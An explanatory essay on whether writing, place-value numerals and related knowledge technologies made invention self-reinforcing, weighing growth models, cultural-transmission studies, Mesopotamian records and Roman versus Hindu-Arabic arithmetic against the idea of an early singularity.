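# How writing, mathematics, printing and organised science sped up invention, and why this is read as an early singularity

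## What it means for progress to reinforce itself

Progress reinforces itself when its results raise the rate of further progress. Writing, written arithmetic, the printing press and organised science all changed how people record, calculate, copy and check what they know. The claim is that such inventions make further inventing easier, so their effects compound. Someone who can read how an earlier builder made a pump does not have to work it out again, and can spend the time on a better one. If some of what people invent this way makes reading, calculating or copying easier still, the next round of inventing goes faster.

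Some writers go much further and place writing, printing and science on a single accelerating curve that they expect to end in a technological singularity. This is a supposed point at which technology changes so fast that human affairs as we know them cannot continue and nobody can predict what follows. In the best-known version, the last step is a machine that designs better machines, a process the statistician I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. On this view, writing and printing were early, slow stages of the same self-reinforcing process. Whether they were depends partly on the history of each invention and partly on what "accelerating" means, because people use the word for several patterns of growth that lead to very different futures.

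### Tools and knowledge technologies

A knowledge technology is a technique or institution for recording, calculating, copying or checking knowledge. Examples include writing, numerals, printing and scientific journals. With writing, people can record a calendar, a recipe for steel or a method of surveying and pass it on to someone they will never meet. Ploughs, windmills and steam engines are not knowledge technologies. A heavy plough, for example, turns more soil in a day than a light one but doesn't help anyone design the next plough.

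In his 1957 work on hybrid corn, the economist Zvi Griliches drew a similar distinction. Double-cross hybridization let breeders produce many varieties of corn, each suited to its own locality, whereas an ordinary discovery would have given them one. Griliches called it "the invention of a method of inventing". *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, 2019) discusses his work and adds the example of optical lenses, which were useful as spectacles and opened new fields of study as microscopes and telescopes. The distinction therefore depends on how an invention is used as well as what it is. Methods of inventing also include ways of organising people, such as the university.

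*Major Transitions in Technology*, an essay on the writer Kevin Kelly's blog The Technium, divides history by a related criterion, changes in how people organise information. These include the moves from oral lore to writing and mathematical notation, from scripts to printing, and from scholarly knowledge to science. The list leaves out iron, steam power and electricity. The essay has no measurements to show that invention sped up after each step.

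The distinction between knowledge technologies and other tools is not completely sharp. A better plough feeds more people, and some of them invent things. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones, 2004), a survey of how economists treat knowledge, quotes William Petty arguing in 1682 that one is more likely to find an "ingenious curious man" among 4 million people than among 400. This indirect effect may be large over thousands of years, but almost any tool that keeps people alive has it. A knowledge technology also speeds up invention directly.

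### Why a larger stock of knowledge could help discovery, or hinder it

Any number of workshops can use the same design for a drill at once, though only one can use the drill itself. Economists call ideas nonrival for this reason. Jones gives the example of a computer chip. Once engineers have the design, one factory or ten can work from it without anyone having to invent it again. Thomas Jefferson made the same point in 1813 by comparing an idea to a candle, which can light another without losing any of its own light. So an economy that doubles its workers, machines and materials should double its output, and if it also doubles its useful knowledge, its output should more than double.

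*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), written for the funder then called Open Philanthropy, illustrates this with a worked example. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and makes one unit of output a year. Over a generation it invests enough to add one unit to each stock. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises from 1 to 4. The economy can then invest four times as much, which adds four units to each stock. Each stock triples from 2 to 6, and output rises by 3 × 3 to 36. A generation later, output reaches 1,764. If technology stays fixed at one unit, output doubles each generation, from 1 to 2, 4 and 8.

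That example takes two things for granted. The first is that an idea, once somebody has it, is at work everywhere. In practice a design that exists in one manuscript in one library is of use only to people who can get to the library and read the script. The cost to a person, in money, time and travel, of finding and using knowledge that someone else already has is the access cost, and most of what writing and printing could do for invention they would have to do by lowering it. (The other assumption is that research keeps buying new technology at the same price, which is where the trouble with fish comes in, below.)

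New ideas are also made by combining old ones. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) describes Gutenberg's press as a combination of movable type, paper, ink, advances in metallurgy and a wine press. It also cites patent research by Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas, who found that half of US patents in the 1800s combined older technologies in a way nobody had patented before, and that over three quarters of recent ones do. The number of possible combinations grows quickly. If a recipe can include or leave out each of ten ingredients, there are 1,024 possible recipes, and an eleventh ingredient doubles that number. Twenty steps can be ordered in so many ways that a person trying one order every second since the universe began would have tried less than a fifth of them.

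Most of those possibilities are worthless. The economist George Akerlof, on hearing a calculation of this sort, is said to have asked how many of the combinations were like chicken ice cream. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, compares invention to a research station that cross-pollinates plants to get better ones. He argues that invention is limited by people's capacity to develop ideas into usable form, since they never run short of ideas to try. In a formal model by Jones, the vast number of combinations produces only steady exponential growth. If Weitzman is right, a technique that helps people test and discard ideas may do more for invention than one that only gives them more ideas.

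People may find the obvious ideas first and leave the hard ones for their successors, just as each fish caught in a pond stocked with 100 may make the next one harder to catch. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2021) contrasts this with the "standing on shoulders" effect, in which past discoveries make today's researchers more productive. Logic alone doesn't settle which effect is stronger. Jones interprets the modern American data as showing that each percentage improvement has been getting harder to find, though that need not hold for a society that has just acquired an alphabet.

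### A rule for the growth rate

One short formula covers all of these possibilities:

g = s·A^B

Here A is the level of whatever is growing (knowledge, population or output), g is its growth rate as a percentage per year, and s sets the general pace. The growth exponent B determines how g changes as A rises. When A doubles, g doubles if B is 1, stays the same if B is 0, and halves if B is −1. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), a mathematical study of AI systems that help to build their successors, uses the same rule in the form dA/dt = kA^r, where r is 1 + B.

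Suppose A starts at 1 and grows continuously, at a rate that starts at 1% a year, so s is 0.01.

With B = −1, the growth rate halves each time A doubles, so A gains 0.01 every year and grows linearly. The first doubling takes 100 years, the second 200 and the third 400.

With B = 0, the growth rate stays at 1% and A doubles about every 69 years. This is exponential growth, like that of money earning compound interest.

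With B = 1, each doubling of A doubles the growth rate, so each doubling takes half as long as the last: 50 years, then 25, then 12.5. The total stays below 100 years for any number of doublings, so the formula reaches infinity at year 100. This is called hyperbolic growth, and with any B above 0 the formula reaches infinity in a finite time.

| Growth exponent | A after t years | A doubles at years | A in year 20 | A in year 50 | A in year 99 |
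|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B = −1 (linear) | 1 + 0.01t | 100, 300, 700 | 1.20 | 1.50 | 1.99 |
| B = 0 (exponential) | e^(0.01t) | 69, 139, 208 | 1.22 | 1.65 | 2.69 |
| B = 1 (hyperbolic) | 1/(1 − 0.01t) | 50, 75, 87.5 | 1.25 | 2.00 | 100 |

In the column for year 20, three processes with very different futures lie within about 4% of one another, and no estimate of medieval output is accurate enough to tell them apart. Ord argues more generally that, without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, measurements over a finite period can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out.

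Much of the misunderstanding about whether progress is accelerating comes from values of B between −1 and 0. With B at −½, A gains more each year than it did the year before, while its percentage growth rate falls. A historian who counts inventions per decade would see acceleration, an economist who computes growth rates would see a slowdown, and both would be right. The "standing on shoulders" and "fishing out the pond" effects can therefore happen at once. Knowledge helps discovery in absolute terms whenever B is above −1, but it raises the percentage rate only when B is above 0. The singularity reading depends on this second, much stronger claim.

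### One-off rises, and what infinity means

A knowledge technology can also speed up progress without any loop. If printed handbooks let a country's craftsmen catch up with what the best of them already knew, output might rise by half over a few decades, after which growth would continue at its old 1%. If instead s jumps from 0.01 to 0.02 while B stays at 0, the doubling time drops from 69 years to 35 and stays there. Both are one-off rises, the first in output and the second in the growth rate, but such rises can be enormous. Ord points out that AI that only ran research at ten times the human pace would deliver a decade of progress every year without changing the underlying shape of the curve.

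People often treat evidence for one of three different claims as evidence for another. "Printing sped up invention" means that the pace rose, "knowledge grows exponentially" means that knowledge grows at a constant percentage rate, and "history is accelerating towards a singularity" requires the rate itself to keep rising. The Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), the popular background to that year's economics prize, reports that income per person in Britain and Sweden has grown by around 1.5% a year for two centuries, after roughly four centuries with hardly any growth. Growth sped up enormously, but within those two centuries it has been steadily exponential, not hyperbolic.

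Mathematicians would call the infinity at year 100 a singularity, meaning only that the curve rises without limit before a definite date. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to do this. The usual view is that something the equation leaves out takes over first. One candidate is delay. Roodman notes that real innovations take time to spread. Ord goes further and proves that if every trip around the feedback loop takes at least some fixed minimum time, growth may outpace every exponential but cannot reach infinity by any given date. With books and schools, each trip includes the years it takes a reader to grow up and become an author, so the minimum is not small.

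A growth rate can rise without the curve being hyperbolic. Ord's example is a quantity that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If the pattern continues, the quantity eventually outgrows any exponential, but unlike hyperbolic growth it stays finite at every date. A *technological* singularity doesn't require infinite growth, only change too fast for people to follow. A hyperbola that fits past data well is therefore some evidence of strong feedback, but rather poor evidence about when anything will happen.

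### Three tests for the historical cases

Three questions help to tell these patterns apart in an actual case:

1. Did the rate of invention rise?
2. Did the new inventions improve the knowledge technology itself, or enlarge the group of people using it?
3. Did the gains continue, or did they level off?

The rate of invention is hard to observe. The Nobel Prize background plots income per person in England and Sweden from 1300 to 1700 and marks heavy ploughs, windmills, the printing press and Newton's laws along a nearly flat line. For most of history, as Roodman observes, better ways to grow wheat or raise sheep led to more people rather than richer ones. Income per person could therefore stay flat while invention sped up, so the flat line doesn't show that these inventions mattered little. Counting inventions directly can also mislead. Societies that write and print leave more traces of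 what they invent, so a jump in recorded inventions may partly reflect more record-keeping.

Asking what the new inventions did helps show whether progress reinforced itself. If printed books on metalwork lead to better locks, printing has helped invention once. But if they lead to better type, printing becomes cheaper and more plentiful, and if they make enough towns rich enough to support schools, more people learn to read. In either case, the next round of invention starts from a stronger position. A larger group of users counts as reinforcement even when the technique does not improve, because more people are then working on problems with the same knowledge.

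Growth normally levels off. An exponential is often the lower part of an S-curve, which flattens as it nears a ceiling. Knowledge technologies have obvious ceilings, since literacy rates can't rise any further once everyone can read. According to the Nobel Prize account, some discoveries made before the Industrial Revolution improved people's lives for a time, but growth "always stopped eventually". Gains that continue at a constant percentage rate put B at 0, so they are not enough to support the singularity reading. B is higher only if the percentage rate keeps rising as knowledge accumulates.

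## Writing and the storage of knowledge

People were making complicated tools long before anyone could write. In Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, foragers made a bone-tipped arrow in 14 steps, using seven tools (four of which had no other purpose), four kinds of wood and six other materials. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, gives the arrow as an example of a skill that people can't easily figure out for themselves. Each generation learned the method from the one before and now and then improved it. Anthropologists call this build-up of skills and knowledge, beyond what one person could invent alone, cumulative culture. Writing added to this process, so the fair way to judge its effect is to compare it with what people could already do by watching and talking.

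### How skills build up and disappear without writing

Someone who learns a craft by watching usually ends up a little worse at it than the person they watched. Henrich's model explains how a group can improve all the same. Everyone in the group tries to copy its most skilled member. The typical learner falls short by an amount α, but learners differ from one another, by an amount β, and occasionally one of them beats the original through luck or experiment. The next round of learners then copies that person. A bigger group is more likely to contain somebody like this. The average change in skill from one round to the next is

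Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where N is the number of learners and ln is the natural logarithm. Skill rises only if N is above e^(α/β − 0.577). Suppose that for a hard craft, such as making fishing nets, α is eight times β. The group then needs about 1,670 learners to keep the craft from decaying. For an easier craft, with α at five times β, 84 are enough. A population with 1,000 learners would slowly lose its nets while it went on improving its clubs.

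Henrich thinks something like this happened in Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, and when Europeans arrived the Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items. Aboriginal people 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all of those and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and spear-throwers. The Tasmanians' ancestors had also made bone tools. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool in layers 7,000 years old, and fifteen for every bone tool in layers 4,000 years old. Bone tools vanish from the record about 3,500 years ago. Stone tools, meanwhile, became somewhat finer, as can happen with a simpler skill in the model. Henrich puts N at about 800, based on an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at European contact. He rejects the cold as an explanation, because Tierra del Fuego had a similar but harsher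 climate and its people, who were at least twice as numerous, had nets, bows and sewn clothing.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute nearly every part of Henrich's account. They argue that bone points are the only artefacts we know the Tasmanians gave up, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Later Tasmanians still made woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which are harder to make, but if Henrich were right, the canoes should have been lost before the bone points.

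The critics also object to the assumption that everyone copies the best person. In small societies children seem to learn mostly from their parents, and in the critics' simulations a group that learns only from parents gains nothing from being large. Henrich had already worked out a mixed case, in which people copy a parent some of the time and the best person the rest of the time. Skill changes more slowly in that case, but the group needs the same number of learners as when everyone copies the best person. The two results are compatible. The remaining disagreement is about whether Tasmanians sought out the best craftspeople at all, which no one can now observe.

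Comparisons between societies are mixed too. Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, studied fishing gear on Pacific islands around the time of early European contact. They scored each tool by its number of working parts. In a newspaper column on the study, Ridley explained that a stick for prying clams off a reef counted as 1 and a baited bamboo crab trap as 16. Across ten island groups, larger populations tended to have more kinds of tool and more complicated ones. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, while Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. But Hawaii had only five and a half times as many kinds of tool as Malekula with 250 times as many people, and some mid-sized populations don't fit the pattern. The Trobriand Islands had 19 kinds, while Yap, with fewer people, had 43.

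Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation, and only two supported the population explanation. One was Kline and Boyd's. The other was *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013), by Mark Collard, one of the critics, and colleagues. In that study, population accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools, and 39% of the variation in the number of parts, among 40 small-scale groups. Four of the six negative studies supported environmental risk instead. Both positive results come from food-producing societies, the kind that went on to invent writing. But larger food-producing societies have more specialists, and full-time craftspeople could make a toolkit more complex without Henrich's mechanism.

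A laboratory experiment can at least isolate the copying. Maxime Derex's team at the University of Montpellier had 366 male students play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Each student watched a video on how to make an arrowhead and a fishing net, and then drew one or the other in each of 15 rounds. Nets earned more but were harder to draw. Between rounds, players saw their group-mates' scores and could study one design step by step. According to Madan's *Bigger groups mean complex cultures*, a repost of a news report by Ed Yong, most copies were worse than the original. Small groups never improved their arrowheads and their nets became simpler, while larger groups improved their arrowheads and maintained the quality of their nets. Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* adds that groups of 8 and 16 did about equally well. The benefit of a larger group may therefore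 level off quite early.

Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that larger groups did worse. In response, Derex (2014), in *Derex et al. reply*, estimated that a player alone had an 80% chance of ending up making the easy arrowhead. If players acted independently, both members of a pair would do so 64% of the time, but all 16 members of the largest groups would do so only 3% of the time. A large group is therefore likely to keep at least one player who makes nets, even if its members are no better individually. Players in larger groups were slightly more likely to make nets, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The results still support the claim that larger groups are better at keeping skills alive, but they provide little evidence about whether being in a group makes people more inventive.

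*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019) reports the opposite effect in a later experiment, in which 543 students folded paper planes in chains of eight "generations". When students saw one plane from the previous generation, flight distance improved by 1.21 metres over the chain. With two planes to learn from, it improved by 0.22 metres, and with four it fell by 0.23, though neither of these changes differed reliably from zero. Unlike Derex's players, these students had to look at every example, including the bad ones, and the more planes they saw, the less closely they copied any of them. The researchers suspect that four planes were too much to hold in mind at once. If they are right, the benefit of a large group depends on people being able to pick out the best example and keep track of its details, and a written record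 could help them do both.

### From clay counters to script

The earliest writing in Mesopotamia helped officials keep track of goods. The archaeologist Denise Schmandt-Besserat set out the best-known account of its origin in *Before Writing* (1992). From about 8000 BCE, people across South-west Asia made small clay tokens shaped like cones, balls and discs. On her view, each stood for a quantity of something, such as a measure of grain. In the fourth millennium BCE, officials began sealing sets of tokens inside hollow clay balls to prevent tampering. Checking the tokens then meant breaking the ball, so some officials pressed them into the outside before sealing them in. These marks made the tokens inside unnecessary, and a flat piece of clay with the same marks could replace the ball. The flat pieces often carried a seal impression as well as the numbers, but no sign for what the official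 was counting.

Around 3350 BCE, scribes at Uruk, a large city in what is now southern Iraq, began to add signs for goods, people and offices. Scholars call the result proto-cuneiform. It had hundreds of signs, many of which nobody can yet read.

Tokens explain the number signs better than they explain the other signs. In *Seals and signs*, Kelley, Cartolano and Ferrara (2024) looked for another source in cylinder seals, small engraved cylinders that officials rolled across wet clay to leave a picture. They matched a few proto-cuneiform signs to seal designs about transporting jars and textiles. The designs predate the script, dating from about 4400 to 3400 BCE according to Antiquity's *Rolling back the origins of writing* (2024). Kelley said the motifs were "used in similar ways" before and after writing was invented, according to Artnet News' *Do These Ancient Seals Unlock Clues to the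 Origins of Writing?* The matches cover only a handful of the script's hundreds of signs, but they make it less likely that writing descended from tokens alone. Officials also went on using seals and tokens long after they had a script. In 2014 John MacGinnis and colleagues described hundreds of tokens from an Assyrian administrative building of the first millennium BCE.

Some researchers think people kept records far earlier. Bennett Bacon and colleagues argued in 2023 that rows of dots and lines beside animals in Ice Age cave art count the lunar months from spring to the animals' mating season. Other specialists dispute both the choice of images and the interpretation of the marks. Even if Bacon's team is right, people used the marks for a very long time to record only one kind of fact, and there is no sign that the marks grew into a general way of writing things down.

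*Archaic Bookkeeping* (Hans Nissen, Peter Damerow and Robert Englund, 1993) discusses an account tablet from Uruk's later phase, around 3100 BCE, that illustrates what proto-cuneiform could do. The scribe pressed round and wedge-shaped marks into the clay. Each size of mark stands for a different measure of capacity, and together they total about 135,000 litres. A drawing of an ear of grain identifies the goods as barley. A sign for time, with its own number marks, gives a period of 37 months. Two more signs, which scholars read as "Kushim", name either the official in charge or the office. The tablet has no verb, so a stranger can't tell whether the barley was coming in or going out, though the people who kept the accounts presumably could.

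About 85% of the surviving proto-cuneiform tablets are administrative. Most of the rest are word lists that scribes copied as training. The earliest known Sumerian literature dates from about 2600 BCE, and the oldest surviving law collection from about 2100. Medical recipes and worked mathematical procedures are rare before 2000. Part of the delay was technical, because a system without grammar can't record a story or an instruction. Scribes gradually got round this by using signs for their sounds. In Sumerian the words for "arrow" and "life" both sounded like *ti*, so the drawing of an arrow could stand for either. (Accounting was not the only way into writing. The oldest substantial body of Chinese writing, from about 1200 BCE, records questions that diviners put to the spirits.)

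### What a written record adds

*Computational foundations of the human world* (Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) compares writing to a computer's external memory, which saves a society from solving the same problem again. The paper offers this as a way of looking at history and doesn't measure the saving. The Kushim tablet is a modest example. An official could perhaps have remembered three years of barley figures, but probably not accurately, and a superior could not have inspected the official's memory.

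A text also reaches people who never meet its author, which makes knowledge easier to obtain. Henrich wrote his equation for societies without writing, but it can be used to estimate roughly how much this could matter. Doubling the number of learners adds only about 0.69β to the change in skill per round, because N enters through a logarithm. Better copying lowers α. For the hard craft above, cutting α by an eighth reduces the number of learners the group needs from about 1,670 to about 620. If written instructions improved copying that much, they would do more for the craft than doubling the population.

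In the same equation, skill improves because learners vary, so a text that made every copy perfect would preserve a craft without improving it. Scribes at Uruk drew up a list of officials and professions, and their successors were still copying it more than a thousand years later, long after many of the titles had gone out of use.

Writing also lets people rearrange and compare information in ways that speech does not. The anthropologist Jack Goody argued in *The Domestication of the Savage Mind* (1977) that lists and tables matter more for this than written speech. A listener has to take items in the order the speaker gives them, whereas a reader can start anywhere, sort them and notice two that don't belong together. In a table with a row for each field and a column for each month, a reader can spot a missing harvest by its empty box.

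Babylonian astronomy is perhaps the best example of knowledge that people could hardly have built up without records. Observers in Babylon kept regular diaries of the sky from at least the seventh century BCE. Later astronomers predicted Jupiter's appearances from records made 71 years earlier, and Saturn's from records made 59 years earlier. An astronomer would have been lucky to see one full cycle of either planet in a working life, and would have needed at least two to recognise the pattern.

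Writing also makes errors easier to find, because a reader can compare a copy with its source, while spoken words are gone once said. Many proto-cuneiform accounts list separate amounts on the front and give the total on the back, so anyone who could add could check them. Scribes also made mistakes, which later copies repeated. People can check a text without writing, too. Reciters of the Vedas, the oldest Hindu scriptures, learn some passages in fixed patterns that repeat neighbouring words forwards, backwards and forwards again, which makes an omission easy to hear. But this takes years of training, which people undertook for sacred texts and would not have undertaken for grain accounts.

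### Whether literacy changes how people think

Plato's *Phaedrus*, from the fourth century BCE, contains the classic objection to writing. Socrates tells of the Egyptian god Theuth, who offers writing to King Thamus as an aid to memory. Thamus answers that people will stop exercising their memories and will seem wise without being wise. Socrates adds his own complaint that a text can't answer questions and repeats the same words to everyone, including readers who misunderstand them.

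The usual reply is that reading may weaken a person's memory, but writing lets a society keep far more knowledge. Walter Ong, a historian of literacy, also pointed out that Plato had to put the objection in writing to make it effective. Neither point addresses Socrates' own complaint, which is more serious for toolmaking. Harry Collins, a sociologist, found in 1974 that no laboratory he studied had built a working version of a new type of laser from published descriptions alone. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already made one. If physicists couldn't do it from paper, a bronze-caster with a recipe would surely have struggled too. Socrates did allow that writing can remind people of what they already know, as a recipe would remind a trained caster.

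Goody and Ong argued the opposite of Thamus. In *The Consequences of Literacy* (1963), Goody and Ian Watt argued that alphabetic writing helped the Greeks to develop logic and to separate history from myth, because people can compare old written statements with new ones and see the contradictions. In *Orality and Literacy* (1982), Ong went further and claimed that writing restructures consciousness and makes abstract thought possible. He relied heavily on interviews by the psychologist Alexander Luria in Soviet Central Asia in the early 1930s. When Luria showed people a hammer, a saw, a hatchet and a log, those who couldn't read tended to keep all four together, because tools are no use without wood. Those with some education removed the log. But they had also been to school, often on new collective farms, so being able to read may have had little to do with their choice.

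Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole found a way to separate the effects of literacy from those of schooling by studying the Vai people of Liberia. The Vai have their own script, which one of them invented in the 1830s. They learn it from friends and relatives, without school, and use it mostly for letters and personal records. Other Vai learn to read the Qur'an in Arabic, or English at school, and many don't read at all. Scribner and Cole gave hundreds of Vai adults tests of sorting, memory and reasoning, and reported the results in *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981). People who read only the Vai script did no better overall than people who couldn't read. Schooling did help, chiefly when people had to explain their answers. Each script was associated with narrower skills related to its use. Vai readers were better at explaining a board game to someone who couldn't see it, a task similar to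 writing a letter, and people who had studied the Qur'an were better at recalling a growing list of words in order.

This is strong evidence against the idea that learning to read, on its own, gives a person new powers of reasoning. It is weaker evidence against Goody's argument about societies. Goody replied that tests of individuals can't detect what a tradition of texts does over centuries, and the Vai had no large body of scholarship in their script for readers to build on. To explain how writing helped invention, it is enough that written records are useful, as a list on clay is to an accountant, even if they don't change how people think.

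### Whether toolmaking sped up after writing

There is surprisingly little evidence that writing sped up invention, at least for its first two thousand years. In *Man Makes Himself* (1936), the archaeologist V. Gordon Childe compared the periods before and after the first cities. The centuries before about 3000 BCE had produced irrigation canals, the plough, sailing boats, wheeled vehicles, copper-working and much else, with writing and bronze among the last. For the two thousand years or so that followed, Childe could name only four advances of similar importance: a better number notation in Babylonia, cheap iron smelting, the alphabet, and aqueducts to supply cities. He blamed the new class system, in which rulers had plenty of labour and little reason to save it.

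A list like that depends on what its author thinks important, and archaeologists have revised some of the dates. Earlier inventors may also have taken the easier ideas. Childe's comparison makes it hard to believe that writing gave toolmaking a large and rapid boost, though it doesn't show that writing slowed invention.

One reason is that very few toolmakers could read. A common estimate is that about 1% of ancient Egyptians were literate. William Harris, in *Ancient Literacy* (1989), put literacy in the Roman Empire as a whole below about 15%, some three thousand years after writing began at Uruk. The people who could write had often trained to avoid manual work. In an Egyptian text that schoolboys copied, a father urges his son to become a scribe and remarks that a coppersmith stinks worse than fish roe. Some Mesopotamian scholars narrowed the audience further by ending their tablets with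 a warning that only the initiated might read them. Writing also couldn't store a metalworker's knowledge unless somebody who understood the metal wrote it down.

The Inca show how much a society could achieve without a script in the ordinary sense. By the early sixteenth century they ruled perhaps ten million people along the Andes, with suspension bridges, terraced mountainsides, state storehouses and some 40,000 kilometres of road. They kept records on khipus, knotted cords in which the type and position of each knot gave a number. Gary Urton and Carrie Brezine showed in 2005 that figures on some khipus from Puruchuco, near Lima, add up to figures on others, which suggests that local accounts may have been passed up to a higher office. Whether khipus could also record words is an open question. In 2017 Sabine Hyland counted 95 distinct signs on two khipus from the village of Collata, enough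 for a script based on syllables, but these khipus date from after the Spanish conquest and no one has fully deciphered them.

So large-scale engineering doesn't need writing. The Inca are weaker evidence against the need for records in general, since khipus served much the same purpose as the tablets at Uruk. The Inca had also inherited much of their technology, including terraces, canals and parts of the road system, from earlier Andean states that had no script either. It would help to know whether invention was slower in the Andes than in Mesopotamia, but the two regions differed in much more than writing. People in Mesopotamia also had draught animals and trading partners from Egypt to India.

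Writing fed back into itself, as simpler scripts and lighter materials made it easier for more people to read, write and add to the written stock. Scribes needed years to learn the hundreds of signs in cuneiform. Around 1800 BCE, speakers of a Semitic language in Egypt or Sinai used some Egyptian signs, each for a single consonant, which reduced the script to fewer than thirty letters. Papyrus and later paper were lighter than clay. However, the first alphabet came about fifteen centuries after the first tablets, and an easier script was not enough by itself for many people to learn to read. Most of the world's adults still could not read at the start of the twentieth century.

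## Place-value numerals and written calculation

Officials at Uruk wrote numbers before anyone could write a sentence, but recording a number and calculating with it are separate tasks. Until the late Middle Ages, most Europeans recorded numbers in Roman numerals and calculated with counters on a board or on their fingers. The digits 0 to 9 let them do both with the same signs. Teachers of the new arithmetic also left more than a thousand manuals, so historians can trace its spread city by city, which they can't do for early writing.

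### The same sum in two notations

In place-value notation, a digit's value depends on its position. The 4 in 47 means forty, the 4 in 470 means four hundred, and a zero marks an empty place. A Roman X means ten wherever it appears, though in pairs such as XC the ten is subtracted.

We can multiply 47 by 36 using Hindu-Arabic numerals, the digits 0 to 9. Six sevens are 42, so we write 2 and carry 4. Six fours are 24, and the carried 4 makes 28, so the first line is 282. Three sevens are 21, so we write 1 and carry 2. Three fours are 12, and the carried 2 makes 14, which gives 141. Because the 3 stands for thirty, we move this line one place left, making it 1,410. The two lines add up to 1,692.

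To multiply 47 by 36 in Roman numerals, it helps to write 47 as XXXXVII, as Romans often did, and 36 as XXXVI. Multiplying 47 by X turns every X into C, every V into L and every I into X, which gives CCCCLXX. XXXVI has three Xs, so this result is counted three times. Multiplying by V gives LLLL, XXV and VV, and multiplying by I gives XXXXVII. Together these make twelve Cs, seven Ls, twelve Xs, four Vs and two Is. The last step is to exchange small signs for larger ones. Four Vs make two Xs, ten of the fourteen Xs make two Ls, eight of the nine Ls make four Cs, fifteen of the sixteen Cs make three Ds, and two of those make an M. That leaves MDCLXXXXII, or 1,692.

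| | Hindu-Arabic | Roman |
|---|---|---|
| To know by heart | 36 products, from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9, and the sums of single digits | 6 products of I, V and X, and 6 exchanges such as VV = X |
| Single products to work out | 4 | 35 |
| To keep in mind on the way | 2 carried digits | Nothing beyond the heap |
| Signs to write, with the answer | 11 | 47 |

Schlimm and Neth (2008), in *Modeling ancient and modern arithmetic practices*, found the same trade-off when they analysed the elementary steps in computer models they had built of addition and multiplication in both notations. Roman numerals demand less of a person's memory, but reading and writing their many signs takes more steps. They concluded that the two systems are computationally similar, which many people dispute. Roman numerals work very well for addition. To add 47 and 36, a person combines all the signs and exchanges groups of them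 for larger ones until LXXXIII is left, with no table of sums to learn.

### What counters could already do

People who used Roman numerals rarely multiplied on paper. Pupils in a recreated Roman classroom at the University of Reading worked out multiplications and compound interest with Roman numerals. *Ancient Roman teaching methods help modern school children learn maths* (2017) explains that Romans did such sums on an abacus, or on a counting board with dried beans. On a typical board, one line is for ones, the next for tens and the next for hundreds. A counter's value depends on its line, and an empty line serves as a zero. Because the board supplied place value, its users needed numerals only to write down the question and the answer.

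A counting board, however, keeps no record of the steps, so anyone who doubts the answer has to start again. Danna (2021) points out in *Figuring Out* that written digits let people check a calculation without repeating all of it, and that they need no separate device.

Merchants probably gained most from fractions, which reached Europe with the new numerals. Paolo dell'Abaco, a Florentine teacher, set a typical problem in about 1339. A mark of silver, which is 8 ounces, costs 75 soldi in Avignon, and the same silver weighs 8¼ ounces in Genoa. To break even, a merchant has to charge 8 × 75 ÷ 8¼ for each Genoese mark, or 72 soldi and 8 8/11 denari. Roman fractions were based on twelfths and couldn't express eight elevenths. A merchant could have rounded the answer, but bankers who lived on small differences in exchange rates would have lost money by doing so often.

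### From Babylon to the abacus schools

Babylonian scribes were using place value by about 2000 BCE. They counted in sixties, as we still do with minutes and seconds. For many centuries they had no sign for zero, so one mark could mean 1, 60 or 3,600. A full multiplication table would have gone up to 59 × 59, so they looked products up on clay tablets. According to The MIT Press Reader's *Re-counting the Cognitive History of Numerals*, people invented each of the basic structures of written numerals, including place value, several times independently.

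The decimal version with ten digits comes from India, probably from the fifth century CE. The Indian astronomer Brahmagupta gave rules for calculating with zero in 628. In the early ninth century al-Khwarizmi, a mathematician in Baghdad, wrote a guide to Indian calculation, and the word "algorithm" comes from the Latin form of his name. Scholars in Spain translated such works into Latin in the twelfth century, mainly for readers in monasteries and universities who wanted to do astronomy.

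Merchants got the numerals by another route. Leonardo of Pisa, known today as Fibonacci, learned them in Béjaïa, in what is now Algeria, where his father was a customs official. His *Liber abaci* of 1202 explained the digits in Latin and applied them to prices, exchange and the division of profits. By the end of the century Italian cities had "abacus schools", which, despite the name, taught calculation with pen and digits. Boys attended for about two years, usually between the ages of ten and thirteen. Lessons were in Italian, and even small shopkeepers could afford the fees. Pupils included Leonardo da Vinci, Michelangelo and future bankers. Florence had more than 20 such schools over the years.

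These schools made arithmetic much more accessible before printing. A handwritten manual was expensive, but a master could teach from it for decades and then pass it on. With 25 pupils at a time, he could teach more than a hundred people from one manuscript in ten years.

### Why adoption took centuries

The numerals had reached most Italian city-states by the early fifteenth century, according to *Mercantile Arithmetic in Renaissance Italy* (Petrocchi 2016). *The Craft of Indo-Arabic Numerals* (Danna 2026) reports that they took nearly three centuries to become established in northern Europe. In England they began to appear in private accounts only in the 1590s. Samuel Pepys, the diarist, had to take private lessons in basic arithmetic after his appointment to the Navy Board in 1660.

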